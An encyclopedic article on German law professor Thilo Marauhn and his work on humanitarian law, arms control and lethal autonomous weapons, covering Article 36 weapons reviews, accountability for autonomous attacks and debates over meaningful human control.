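# Thilo Marauhn on international law and arms control for lethal autonomous weapons

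## Who Thilo Marauhn is and which law governs weapons

Thilo Marauhn (born 1963) is a German professor of public law and international law at the Justus Liebig University in Giessen. He works mainly on human rights, arms control, and international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. A smaller part of his work concerns armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons systems (autonomous weapons for short). Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In May 2014 he spoke on accountability at the first United Nations expert meeting on such weapons.

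There was early agreement that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts in March 2014, and its report on the meeting, ICRC (2014), treats the point as beyond doubt. The participants disagreed about whether that law is enough. Some thought it was, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new rule requiring and defining "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that a human must keep a sufficient degree of control over each attack. Marauhn approaches this disagreement from two related fields, the law on conduct in war and the law on the possession of weapons.

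### Career

Marauhn studied law and international relations in Mannheim, Aberystwyth, Bonn and Heidelberg, and worked at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg from 1990 to 2001. His 1994 doctoral thesis covered the legal regulation of Germany's renunciation of chemical weapons, according to his staff page, JLU Gießen's *Prof. Dr. Thilo Marauhn*, and a 400-page book on the subject appeared the same year. West Germany had undertaken in 1954 not to manufacture chemical weapons on its territory, and the two German states renounced their manufacture, possession and control in the 1990 treaty that cleared the way for unification. A lawyer studying that history has to work out what it means for a state to promise not to have a weapon, and how others can tell whether it keeps that promise.

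Marauhn continued to work on arms control. The same staff page lists articles on the disarmament that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq, on routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and on the enforcement of arms control treaties. In 2002 he published a comment on the "revolution in military affairs", the then-popular thesis that sensors, networks and precision weapons were transforming war. So his interest in how new military technology affects the law predates the drone debate.

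Marauhn has held the Giessen chair since 2001 and has led the international law research group at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) since 2016. He still held both posts in November 2026, when he received the Federal Cross of Merit First Class for his work on humanitarian law. JLU Gießen's announcement, *Bundesverdienstkreuz 1. Klasse für Prof. Thilo Marauhn* (2026), lists his current posts.

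Marauhn has also been president of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission since 2017. The commission is a permanent body of fifteen experts that investigates alleged violations of humanitarian law. It can investigate only with the consent of the parties, reports its findings to them confidentially, and passes no judgments, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2026). The commission dates from 1991 but carried out its first operational mission only in 2017, at the request of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Marauhn's third five-year term as a member began in March 2022, according to the Asser Institute's *Asser researcher Thilo Marauhn re-elected to the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2021). States voted on the membership for 2027 to 2032 on 20 November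 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Українську експертку вперше в історії обрали до складу Міжнародної гуманітарної комісії* (2026).

Marauhn is a former extraordinary professor of international arms control law at the University of Amsterdam. The university appointed him in September 2021 to a chair set up on behalf of the Asser Institute, a research institute for international law in The Hague, to study arms control agreements and compliance with them. JLU Gießen lists 2026 as the last year of the post.

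Marauhn also works close to government. Since 2014 he has chaired the German Committee for International Humanitarian Law, which brings together federal ministries, the German Red Cross and academics. He sat on the Foreign Office's advisory board on the United Nations from 2008 to 2018. Germany nominated him for the fact-finding commission, though its members serve in a personal capacity. These roles don't make his views those of the German government, but he writes as someone whom states consult rather than as a campaigner.

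### Texts and talks on unmanned and autonomous weapons

His work on these weapons fits into a short list.

- 2010 to 2012: a research project on unmanned armed systems.
- 2012: a paper on armed drones and international law.
- 15 May 2014: a talk on responsibility and accountability at the expert meeting in Geneva.
- 2015: a conference contribution.
- 2017: a conference paper, "An Analysis of International Law Applicable to the Use of Drones", which appears in the university's research portal, JLU Gießen's *Uni.-Prof. Dr. Thilo Marauhn*.
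- 2018: a twelve-page chapter on "meaningful human control" and the law of armed conflict, which appeared in the volume *Dehumanization of Warfare*. The publication list in PRIF's *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn* dates it to 2019.
- 2021: an article with Daniel Mengeler and Vera Strobel on a German court judgment about American drone operations.

In 2022 he and Eric Myjer also edited the *Research Handbook on International Arms Control Law*, a general work on the field.

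This is a small share of what he has published. The Giessen list ranges from the administration of Kosovo to the protection of geographical names for food, and it contains no full theory of autonomous weapons. His 2014 talk and 2018 chapter address autonomy most directly. His papers on drones are mostly not about autonomous weapons.

### What an autonomous weapon is

States have not agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons. For its meeting in March 2014, the ICRC used a working definition that covers weapons that can independently select and attack targets, meaning they have autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. An aircraft does not qualify just because it takes off, navigates and lands by itself. A weapon can qualify without being intelligent, and one speaker at the meeting pointed out that some weapons have had automated critical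 functions for many years.

The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a well-known example. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area where enemy air defences are expected. It circles there while its receiver scans for radar signals and compares them with the types in its memory. When it finds a match, it dives at the source and explodes. People choose the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody chooses or approves the particular radar it destroys.

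A crew on the ground controls a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, watching the camera picture over a satellite link, picking the target and firing the missile. The Reaper is unmanned because nobody sits on board, yet a human makes the same decision that a pilot in a cockpit would make. Conversely, a gun on a ship with a full crew may select its own targets.

The US Department of Defense made finer distinctions in a directive of November 2012, which the ICRC meeting discussed. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator once activated. A supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can stop it in time. Defences against incoming rockets work this way, though the operator has little time to stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets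 that an operator has selected.

The last category is hard to separate from the first. The ICRC's example of a semi-autonomous weapon is a homing munition that flies to a given location and searches there for a pre-programmed category of target, such as tanks. It finds the individual tank by itself, much as the Harpy finds the individual radar. The two weapons differ in how tightly the operator has fixed the place and the group of targets beforehand, which is a matter of degree, so two governments can agree on a rule for "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about which of their weapons it covers.

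The participants in March 2014 gave several reasons why armed forces might want such weapons rather than remotely piloted ones: lower costs, fewer personnel, less danger to their own troops and less reliance on communications links. One participant objected that armed forces could have many of these advantages while keeping remote control over selecting and attacking targets. That seems right for cost and safety. The objection is less convincing where an enemy can jam the link or a rocket arrives faster than an operator can react, and the military argument for autonomy is strongest in those cases.

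### The rules on attack

Most of the legal discussion concerns four rules of humanitarian law. All four are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The first three are also customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the protocol.

Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, so an attacker may have to judge what a person is doing as well as how the person looks.

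Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The comparison is made before the attack, based on what the attacker could know then. The protocol contains no formula for it, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. This last duty is hard to perform if nobody can recall the weapon after launch.

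Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this Article 36 review itself, no international body checks the result, and the protocol does not require the state to publish it.

The experts who met in March 2014 thought that software could not make the qualitative judgements the first three rules require, and was unlikely to be able to in the foreseeable future. They were judging the robots of that year, which coped badly outside simple surroundings, and AI has advanced a long way since. Some of them argued even then that an autonomous weapon could comply with the law if it performed a simple task in a predictable environment, but others doubted that armed forces would restrict it to such conditions. An Article 36 reviewer who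 cannot predict how a weapon will behave can hardly judge whether its use would be lawful, and the ICRC report mentions the lack of standard methods for testing autonomous systems as a difficulty for the review.

### Humanitarian law and arms control law

The rules on attack regulate conduct in war. Apart from the Article 36 review, they do little to regulate which weapons a state stockpiles. Arms control law limits the development, possession, transfer or use of weapons, often with ways to verify that states comply. It applies in peacetime, when most weapons are built and sold.

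Chemical weapons, the subject of Marauhn's thesis, show the difference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but not their production or storage, and many of its parties reserved the right to answer a chemical attack in kind, so large stockpiles remained lawful for most of the century. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, parties may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare and destroy any they have, and admit international inspectors to military sites and to parts of their chemical industry.

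Humanitarian law is mostly enforced after a violation, through the liability of the state, the prosecution of individuals or an inquiry by a body like the fact-finding commission. Arms control law is meant to detect a forbidden weapon before anyone fires it. But it binds only the states that have agreed to the treaty in question, while the basic rules of humanitarian law bind every party to every armed conflict.

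Humanitarian law and arms control law overlap. The ban on using chemical weapons belongs to both, and the Article 36 review requires states to consider, while developing or buying a weapon, whether its use in war would be lawful. The choice between the two has practical consequences for autonomous weapons. Under humanitarian law alone, a state may build such a weapon but must use it lawfully in each attack. An arms control treaty could ban the weapon or permit it only with certain technical features.

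### The CCW and the meeting of May 2014

States took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which combines elements of humanitarian law and arms control. The CCW is a framework treaty with its substantive rules in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of these rules restrict use, as humanitarian law does. A few go further, such as the ban on transferring blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before any army had used these weapons widely. That precedent appealed to people who hoped to regulate autonomous weapons early. However, the convention has no inspectorate, and its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

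In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in April 2013 a coalition of such organisations started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council that asked states to temporarily halt the development and use of these weapons. France, which chaired the CCW's annual meeting that year, proposed that the convention's parties discuss the matter, and in November 2013 they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014. The meeting had a mandate only to discuss the weapons, not to negotiate a treaty, and the French chair was to write the report.

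The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The CCW (2014) agenda divided the legal discussion between two sessions. On the afternoon of 14 May, Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli introduced humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality, precautions and the Article 36 review. The next morning's session covered other areas of international law, with Heyns speaking on human rights and Melzer on the right to use force. Marauhn was assigned the topic of responsibility and accountability for violations. Since other speakers covered whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, he had to address the legal consequences when it fails to do so.

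## How existing law applies to unmanned and autonomous weapons

Marauhn set out his view of armed drones at a parliamentary evening in Berlin on 25 September 2012. The German government wanted to buy armed drones for its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, which until then had used drones only for reconnaissance in Afghanistan and Kosovo. His paper draws on the Giessen research project of 2010 to 2012, which the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung funded. It appeared in the foundation's 2013 working paper *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme*.

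Marauhn discusses existing law, almost entirely as it applies to remotely piloted aircraft. He found the German debate muddled. In his view, people condemned drones when they objected to the American killings of terrorism suspects, and they mixed legal, ethical and strategic objections, which hid how much room the law leaves for political decisions.

### The argument of the drone paper

Marauhn begins with the legal classification of drones, which fall somewhere between crewed aircraft and missiles because they have no crew but can land under control and fly again. He counts them as aircraft, following a 2009 manual in which a Harvard research programme restated the law of air warfare. A state's military drone therefore needs permission to enter another country's airspace, unless the two countries are at war.

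In Marauhn's view, a drone is also not a weapon because, like a fighter jet, it only carries the weapons that do the damage. Existing bans on particular weapons, such as chemical ones, apply to whatever it carries. He found almost no treaty or customary rules on developing, making, buying or owning drones as such, so their legality depends on how a state uses them.

Marauhn considers the use of drones in a war between states lawful in principle. His main test is distinction, and he reviews arguments on both sides. Critics say that operators at a distance are tempted to attack too quickly and cannot search, arrest or talk to the person on the screen. But an operator who is in no danger has more time to look, and the drone can fly closer, circle for longer and carry a thermal camera. However, the operator may receive more information than anyone can process, or the data link may fail. Marauhn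 concludes that drones can improve compliance with distinction if their makers fix these weaknesses and build in safeguards such as a self-destruct mechanism. Compliance also depends heavily on the rules that armed forces give their operators and on whether those rules are followed.

The enemy may in turn lawfully attack the drone, its ground station and its operators. Marauhn thinks civilian contractors also become targets when they take a direct part in the fighting, which includes even maintenance during a mission but probably not preparatory work outside it. He rejects the charge that using drones is perfidy, the crime of winning an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status, because a quiet drone surprises its target without inviting such trust.

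The law is harder to apply in civil wars. It gives neither side combatant status there, so an attacker has to work out who is taking a direct part in the hostilities, often without uniforms to go by. It is also unclear where the conflict zone ends. Marauhn draws on the case law of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, under which the zone depends on the territory that a party to the conflict controls. Pakistan claimed control of the border areas where the Taliban took refuge, so he concludes that the law of the Afghan civil war did not cover most American drone strikes there. By the same reasoning, the law of a civil war hardly applies to a control station in a third country, which favours the side with the better technology.

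Outside armed conflict, the right to life makes most drone attacks unlawful. A state may kill only as a last resort to protect life, normally after a warning, and it may not accept the death of bystanders, even though the law of war sometimes allows this. A targeted killing by drone can rarely meet these conditions. If the attack takes place abroad, the attacking state also needs the other state's consent, a UN Security Council mandate or a valid claim of self-defence.

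Marauhn mentions autonomy in only a few places, and in none of his ten closing theses. Near the start he writes that partly automated aircraft and fully automated processes differ qualitatively, and that lawyers should assess the systems in service before they turn to future ones. Jürgen Altmann, the physicist who wrote the other half of the working paper, argues for preventive arms control, and Marauhn says in a footnote that this argument is convincing for those who see drones as a first step towards automated war. Later he concedes that his classification of drones as carriers may not hold if they can one day decide on attacks themselves, which he says would need separate examination. He also asks how a drone should react when a target loses its military character after launch. He says the operator could step in or artificial intelligence could make the correction, but not whether a correction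 by artificial intelligence would satisfy the law.

### What carries over when the machine selects the target

Some of these steps still apply easily to autonomous weapons. The manual's definition of a military aircraft includes one that a crew under military discipline has only programmed in advance, so an autonomous drone can still be a military aircraft. The right to life outside armed conflict is, if anything, a greater obstacle, because someone must judge in each case whether killing is the last resort.

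The classification as a carrier is open to question even apart from autonomy. The Harpy explodes on its target instead of releasing a missile and flying home, so by Marauhn's own reasoning it is a weapon.

Marauhn's favourable finding on distinction depends most on the human operator, who can observe patiently from a safe control room. That operator is absent when the machine selects the target. The machine still has the better cameras and long flight time, and if it needs no data link it can't lose one, but these advantages help only if its software interprets the sensor data at least as well as the operator would have. Drawing on experience with cruise missiles, Marauhn also demands a way to abort an attack, and he would accept losing the drone to do so. This demand is harder to meet without a link, because the machine itself would have to detect that the target had changed.

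Marauhn's paper contains very little on proportionality in war, so the argument here draws on Stroh's (2016) doctoral thesis from Giessen, *Humanitär-völkerrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für den Einsatz luftgestützter unbemannter militärischer Kampfsysteme im bewaffneten Konflikt*, which covers autonomy in much more depth. Stroh accepts systems in which a person makes every decision to attack. He also accepts systems that attack by themselves while supervised by a person who can overrule them, but only in suitable surroundings. He rejects systems that operate without any human involvement.

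One design Stroh criticizes is the "ethical governor" by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. The software first checks a planned shot against the law and the mission's orders. It then estimates the likely civilian harm and the military advantage, and lets the machine fire only if the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage. Stroh doubts that it could do even the first check correctly. He argues that clearing civilians from an area would not be enough, because soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are protected too, and an unconscious soldier lying next to a rifle looks much like a sniper.

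Stroh's argument rests partly on a forecast that machines were unlikely to match human cognitive abilities within ten to twenty years, and AI has since advanced far faster than he expected. His other argument, that proportionality requires a value judgement, doesn't depend on the state of the technology. If a programmer writes a formula for proportionality into the software, a human has still made the judgement, but in advance and without knowing the circumstances of the attack.

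The Harpy can meet the test of distinction more easily than the test of proportionality. A radar signal of the right type is good evidence of a military objective, but it doesn't show whether civilians live near the radar. The crew can weigh the civilian harm before launch only if it knows enough about the whole search area for as long as the weapon will circle there, which is plausible over open sea and much less so over a city. An autonomous weapon may therefore be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. This fits Marauhn's view that legality depends on use, but it means the decisive judgement comes at launch or earlier, rather than at the moment of attack.

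### How an Article 36 review works

The earliest such judgement is the Article 36 review, which Stroh describes. The duty to review begins while the weapon is still under study and also covers later modifications. "New" means new to the state concerned, so a country that buys a twenty-year-old foreign model still has to review it. Reviewers can't foresee every possible misuse, so they examine the weapon's normal or expected use, and they need the armed forces to tell them what missions are planned.

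They then compare that use with several sets of rules:

- The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries that make the victim's pain worse without adding to the military advantage.
- The reviewers must consider whether it can be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
- It must be possible to direct the weapon at a specific military target.
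- Treaties and customary law forbid or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and expanding bullets.

The British weapons lawyer William Boothby would also have states consider likely future changes in the law when they review a weapon. Stroh acknowledges that no treaty or customary law requires this but supports the idea, because a state that buys an autonomous weapon today may face a ban on it later.

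A weapon that fails should not proceed, though a review can also lead to restrictions on where armed forces may use it. Applying the third test requires engineers as well as lawyers. Stroh cites a press report that American intelligence services flew drone missions until autumn 2010 with targeting software that could be wrong by up to 13 metres. He argues that armed forces would violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks if they knowingly relied on such software in a populated area. He wants reviewers to check every component and how the weapon works with other equipment.

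Marauhn discusses Article 36 briefly, in relation to remotely piloted drones. He accepts that the article covers them, since a carrier of weapons is a "means of warfare" and remote control can count as a "method". But he doubts that they are new, because armies have long used guided missiles and other long-range weapons. Buying armed drones would therefore not trigger the duty to review. Even if it did, he thinks the ministries had probably met it in substance, since the German expert committee on humanitarian law had discussed the matter and the government had addressed the legal questions when answering members of parliament.

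Marauhn had earlier taken a different view. In a footnote, he recalls a preliminary opinion he had helped write for the parliament's technology assessment office, whose report came out in 2011. The opinion found that the conditions of Article 36 were met. He writes that the situation has changed since then but does not say exactly how.

Stroh openly disagrees with Marauhn. He writes that no review of the Bundeswehr's drones had taken place, and that neither committee discussions nor answers to parliamentary questions could replace one. Stroh has the better case here. In another footnote, Marauhn himself endorses the reading that any weapon can be new to the state that acquires it, and armed drones would have been new to the Bundeswehr. Marauhn also notes that the government had not yet answered the main parliamentary inquiry about buying and using them. A review is meant to establish what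 a particular model will do on a particular mission, and a general debate about drones can't do that.

The gap would matter more for autonomous weapons, because so much depends on testing. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, but only in conditions like those of the trials. An enemy will try to create different conditions, for example with decoys or disguises. If the system keeps learning after the tests, the results describe an earlier version of the software.

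A state can avoid the last problem by freezing the software before deployment, but it then has to decide which later updates are large enough to require a new review. Stroh warned that autonomy could be introduced gradually in this way, through better electronics in an existing model rather than a new weapon that everybody would notice.

### Whether existing law is enough

Article 36 was also central to a conference on the "dehumanization of warfare" in Frankfurt (Oder) on 13 and 14 February 2015, from which Marauhn's later chapter on human control came. *Tagungsbericht über die internationale wissenschaftliche Tagung „Dehumanization of Warfare“* (Singer and Neugebauer 2015) gives the overall finding that existing law covers autonomous weapons satisfactorily and that no new rules were needed for the time being. On this view, the same norms apply as to any other weapon, and if a machine can't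 comply with them, the fault lies with the technology and using it is unlawful. The report also dismisses "meaningful human control" as a legal standard. Singer and Neugebauer don't attribute these views to individual speakers, so they can't be credited to Marauhn.

Participants disagreed more than the finding suggests. Some doubted that any artificial system could ever weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Others saw a benefit in machines that have no instinct for self-preservation, because they can take greater risks to identify a target before firing. Participants worried less about weapons at sea, where military targets are usually isolated.

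Participants also disagreed about whether Article 36 could keep immature technology off the battlefield, which the conference report calls a matter of faith. Sceptics pointed to the many states that had ignored inconvenient rules and built whatever was technically possible. Others trusted states to comply. Some participants called for more openness about the reviews. This is a serious weakness in the overall finding, because a rule that applies to every weapon can still fail to stop an unlawful one if the only reviewer is the state that wants it.

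The finding had met opposition before the conference. At the UN meeting in Geneva on 15 May 2014, Heather Roff read out a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that Altmann had helped to found in 2009 and that is unrelated to the Red Cross committee. She noted that the experts who had spoken the day before had all said that humanitarian law could govern autonomy (ICRAC 2014). She said that many other legal experts had doubts about both compliance and accountability, and she hoped that states would listen to them too.

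Roff did not name anyone, but she presumably meant Melzer, Waxman and Sassòli, who had spoken the previous afternoon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, Waxman's topic was the implementation of Article 36 and the law on conduct in war, and Sassòli's was the advantages and problems of autonomous weapons compared with other weapons.

The number of lawyers with doubts doesn't prove much. Roff's stronger argument was that autonomous systems behave probabilistically "by definition" and are therefore unpredictable. She used it mainly to argue that a commander could not be held responsible for them, but unpredictability is also a problem for Article 36 reviewers.

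The argument goes too far as a statement about all autonomous weapons. The Harpy compares signals with a fixed list, and a system that works with probabilities can still be very reliable. The argument is much stronger against weapons that continue to learn in the field, and some participants in Frankfurt (Oder) came close to sharing it. Singer and Neugebauer report that one proposal there was to ban systems that can teach themselves something nobody foresaw. That would be a new rule, and it is hard to see why anyone would need it if the Article 36 review worked as intended.

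## Accountability and human control over an autonomous attack

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, no person chose that particular target, so lawyers have to look for an earlier human act to attach responsibility to. In his May 2014 talk in Geneva, Marauhn attached it to the launch of the weapon.

### The launch as the decisive moment

Two short accounts record what Marauhn said. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, summarises the talk from notes that members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took at the meeting. Marauhn covered state responsibility and individual criminal liability, and he called accountability primarily a matter of command and control rather than technology. He said the decisive point in time is "the launching of the attack", and that the programmer, the commander or the civilian supervisor would not escape humanitarian or criminal law. The other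 account, a critical reply from the same session, confirms the central point about the launch.

For a lawyer, the launch is an appealing point at which to assign responsibility, because a person still decides something then, as the crew of the radar-hunting Harpy does. The wording of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also fits this approach. It makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A judge would have to ask what the commander knew at the launch, even if software picked the target afterwards.

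But the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after the launch, and an operator who watches the attack over a data link and fails to abort it may commit a separate violation. The launch is therefore the last decisive moment only for a weapon that nobody can recall. In his 2012 paper on drones, Marauhn himself demanded a way to abort attacks.

### What states and individuals answer for

A state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. Attribution is easy for an autonomous attack because, under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, including launching a weapon. It doesn't matter that the machine has no legal personality.

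Proving a breach is harder because the rules on attack depend heavily on what the attackers could expect and which precautions were feasible. If a commander took every feasible precaution and had good reason to expect no civilians, the state may have broken no rule even if civilians died.

Individual criminal responsibility normally requires intent and knowledge. This requirement is simple to apply when a commander releases a weapon over a crowded market knowing that it will attack anyone there, or when a programmer deliberately writes the software for that purpose. It is harder to assign responsibility for harm that nobody wanted and somebody only half expected.

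Command responsibility doesn't help much, because it makes superiors liable when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime. The problem is older than autonomy. After Marauhn's talk, Australia asked how command responsibility applies when an existing guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses its target. Lawyers usually treat such a miss as an accident unless they can show that someone was at fault.

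Speakers at the 2015 conference in Frankfurt (Oder) also discussed this problem. According to Singer and Neugebauer, one argument was that autonomous weapons might even make a prosecutor's work easier, because handing the decision to the machine already links a human to everything that follows. The requirement of intent was still hard to meet. The difficult cases lie between recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and *dolus eventualis*, a continental law concept that applies when a person foresees a harm as possible and accepts it.

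International courts have differed on whether knowingly taking a risk is enough for criminal liability. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, while judges of the International Criminal Court held in 2009 that the Rome Statute's general rule on intent does not cover *dolus eventualis*. Marauhn focuses on the launch, which identifies the act a court should examine but not how much risk a commander may knowingly take.

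### Akerson's reply

David Akerson gave the critical reply on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In his statement, ICRAC (2014), he agrees that people can be held accountable for releasing a weapon. But he objects that with an autonomous weapon, the human has delegated authority to a machine, so the last human decision is no longer the final one.

Akerson anticipated the objection that the machine only follows a program written by people. He replied that the program is part of the system, so the system operates under its own control. He added that autonomous systems are so complex that humans cannot anticipate the conditions a system will encounter or predict what it will do, even if nothing malfunctions. It was also unclear whether only humans would write the programs, since software engineers were automating more and more of the coding. He asked whether humans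 were not gradually handing control and responsibility to machines.

The argument about delegation is the weaker part of this reply. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, and the US delegation had both told the meeting that weapons respond to inputs according to criteria people have set, and don't make decisions. A sea mine's fuse also sets it off long after the crew that laid it has left, but this doesn't relieve the crew of responsibility.

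Akerson's point about foresight is stronger, because Marauhn's approach relies on what the commander knew at launch. If the commander could not have known what the weapon would encounter, a court has little to examine. Akerson's remark about automated coding also looks more convincing now than it did in 2014.

A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and releases it near civilians has knowingly taken a risk, which partly answers the point about foresight. According to Singer and Neugebauer, the first panel in Frankfurt (Oder) concluded that autonomy does not change the rules on responsibility, least of all when someone deliberately gives up control of events by using a weapon that can learn. That seems right about blame, but a conviction would require a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient, and courts differ on this.

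### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no one can be held legally responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) presents the best-known argument that such gaps will occur, examining criminal law and then civil law. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon intending to kill civilians is liable, as with any other weapon. If the commander neither intended nor foresaw the harm, direct liability fails for lack of intent, and command responsibility fails because no subordinate committed a crime.

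Victims who sue for damages face other obstacles. Many legal systems give armed forces immunity, and American law often protects military manufacturers too. Product liability law is also poorly suited to products that act in ways their designers didn't foresee. The report considers compensating victims without proof of fault, but finds this insufficient because it assigns no blame. Presenting these findings in Geneva in April 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) described the lack of accountability as "inherent" in fully autonomous weapons.

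That word is too strong, because the report itself accepts that a commander who deliberately misuses such a weapon can be guilty. The gap concerns unintended harm, which often goes unpunished under criminal law even when humans do all the aiming. Autonomy may still make the gap much wider if armed forces replace many decisions to fire, each of which a court could examine, with one general decision to release the weapon.

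Robin Geiss, a German professor of international law, focused on holding the state accountable. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement to the third CCW expert meeting, Geiss (2016) accepted that the usual models of accountability presuppose control or foreseeability, and that more autonomy means less of both. He proposed that states have a duty to manage the risk by testing their weapons, restricting where they operate and monitoring them. Careless deployment would then itself be a breach, whatever the machine later did. He also considered strict liability, under which a state pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. A 1972 convention already makes a state that launches a satellite absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground.

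Geiss's proposal addresses the difficulty of proving a breach, which Marauhn's focus on the launch does not remove. But no treaty imposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, so states would have to create it. They might also refuse to pay for every civilian death, since humanitarian law accepts some civilian deaths in lawful attacks by human soldiers. Compensation paid by the state does not deter a reckless officer the way the threat of prison might. Human Rights Watch and Geiss can both be right, since Human Rights Watch is mostly concerned with personal blame and Geiss with the duties of the state.

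States have since endorsed accountability in general terms through the Group of Governmental Experts, the formal CCW body that succeeded the informal meetings, which affirmed it as a guiding principle. But Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, argues that a mechanism for assigning it is still needed. *Humanity in War*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, finds that criminal law was not designed for autonomous machines and that applying it to them could leave nobody accountable. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, describes individual criminal responsibility as a subject of renewed debate.

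In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even assuming that such weapons follow the rules on attack better than humans do. If they are right, a perfect system of liability would not settle the debate over these weapons.

### The case for meaningful human control

States could require a human to keep enough control over an autonomous attack to be answerable for it, instead of finding someone to hold liable afterwards. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and its director spoke on the same day as Marauhn. Nash (2014) argues in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that humanitarian law requires human commanders to judge the legality of each attack.

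Six months later a colleague, Boillot (2014), described the legal position more cautiously in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, saying that human control is implicit in the existing law on the use of force but that no rule explicitly requires it.

Most states that spoke in May 2014 stressed the importance of meaningful human control. According to Wareham, only India and the United States seemed hesitant about the concept in the closing session. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate" levels of human judgement. Germany thought that meaningful human control might not be a legal principle but could guide the discussion, and the Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. Matthew Waxman, one of the legal experts, warned that the concept could call many existing weapons into question.

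Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019) tried to make the phrase more specific, starting from three objections to autonomous weapons: they could not comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, they would probably create an accountability gap, and they would violate human dignity. To meet these objections, a human must be able to stop a strike that would go wrong, must know and decide enough for a court to hold them responsible, and must make the moral decision about life and death.

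This makes the slogan more like a test. An operator who has two seconds to approve whatever appears on the screen is formally in control but does none of these jobs properly. But the test is only as sound as the objections behind it. Better software weakens the objection about compliance. The objection from dignity doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs, but not everyone accepts it.

### Marauhn's chapter on the concept

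Marauhn addresses meaningful human control most directly in his chapter "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law", published in the conference volume *Dehumanization of Warfare* (Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer, 2018). His institute in Frankfurt lists the same pages under a more neutral title, *The Notion of Meaningful Human Control* (Marauhn, 2019). According to the table of contents, the chapter moves from the politics of terminology to time and place in targeting, then to predictability and intent, and then to value-based decisions. The headings all name problems except the last, which proposes meeting the challenges of autonomous weapons by "contextual application of the law".

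The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof wrote in a 2016 essay that states, supporters of a ban and its opponents could all endorse meaningful human control because nobody knew what it meant in practice. This vagueness helps diplomats to keep talking, but it also lets a government support the phrase without giving up any weapon. Crootof wanted to keep the concept and proposed that existing humanitarian law should set a floor for any interpretation of it. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024) still finds the notion relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice.

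Vagueness alone is not a good reason to reject a legal standard. Lawyers work every day with vague terms such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, but they have decades of manuals, training and some case law to help them interpret those terms. They have very little of this for meaningful human control.

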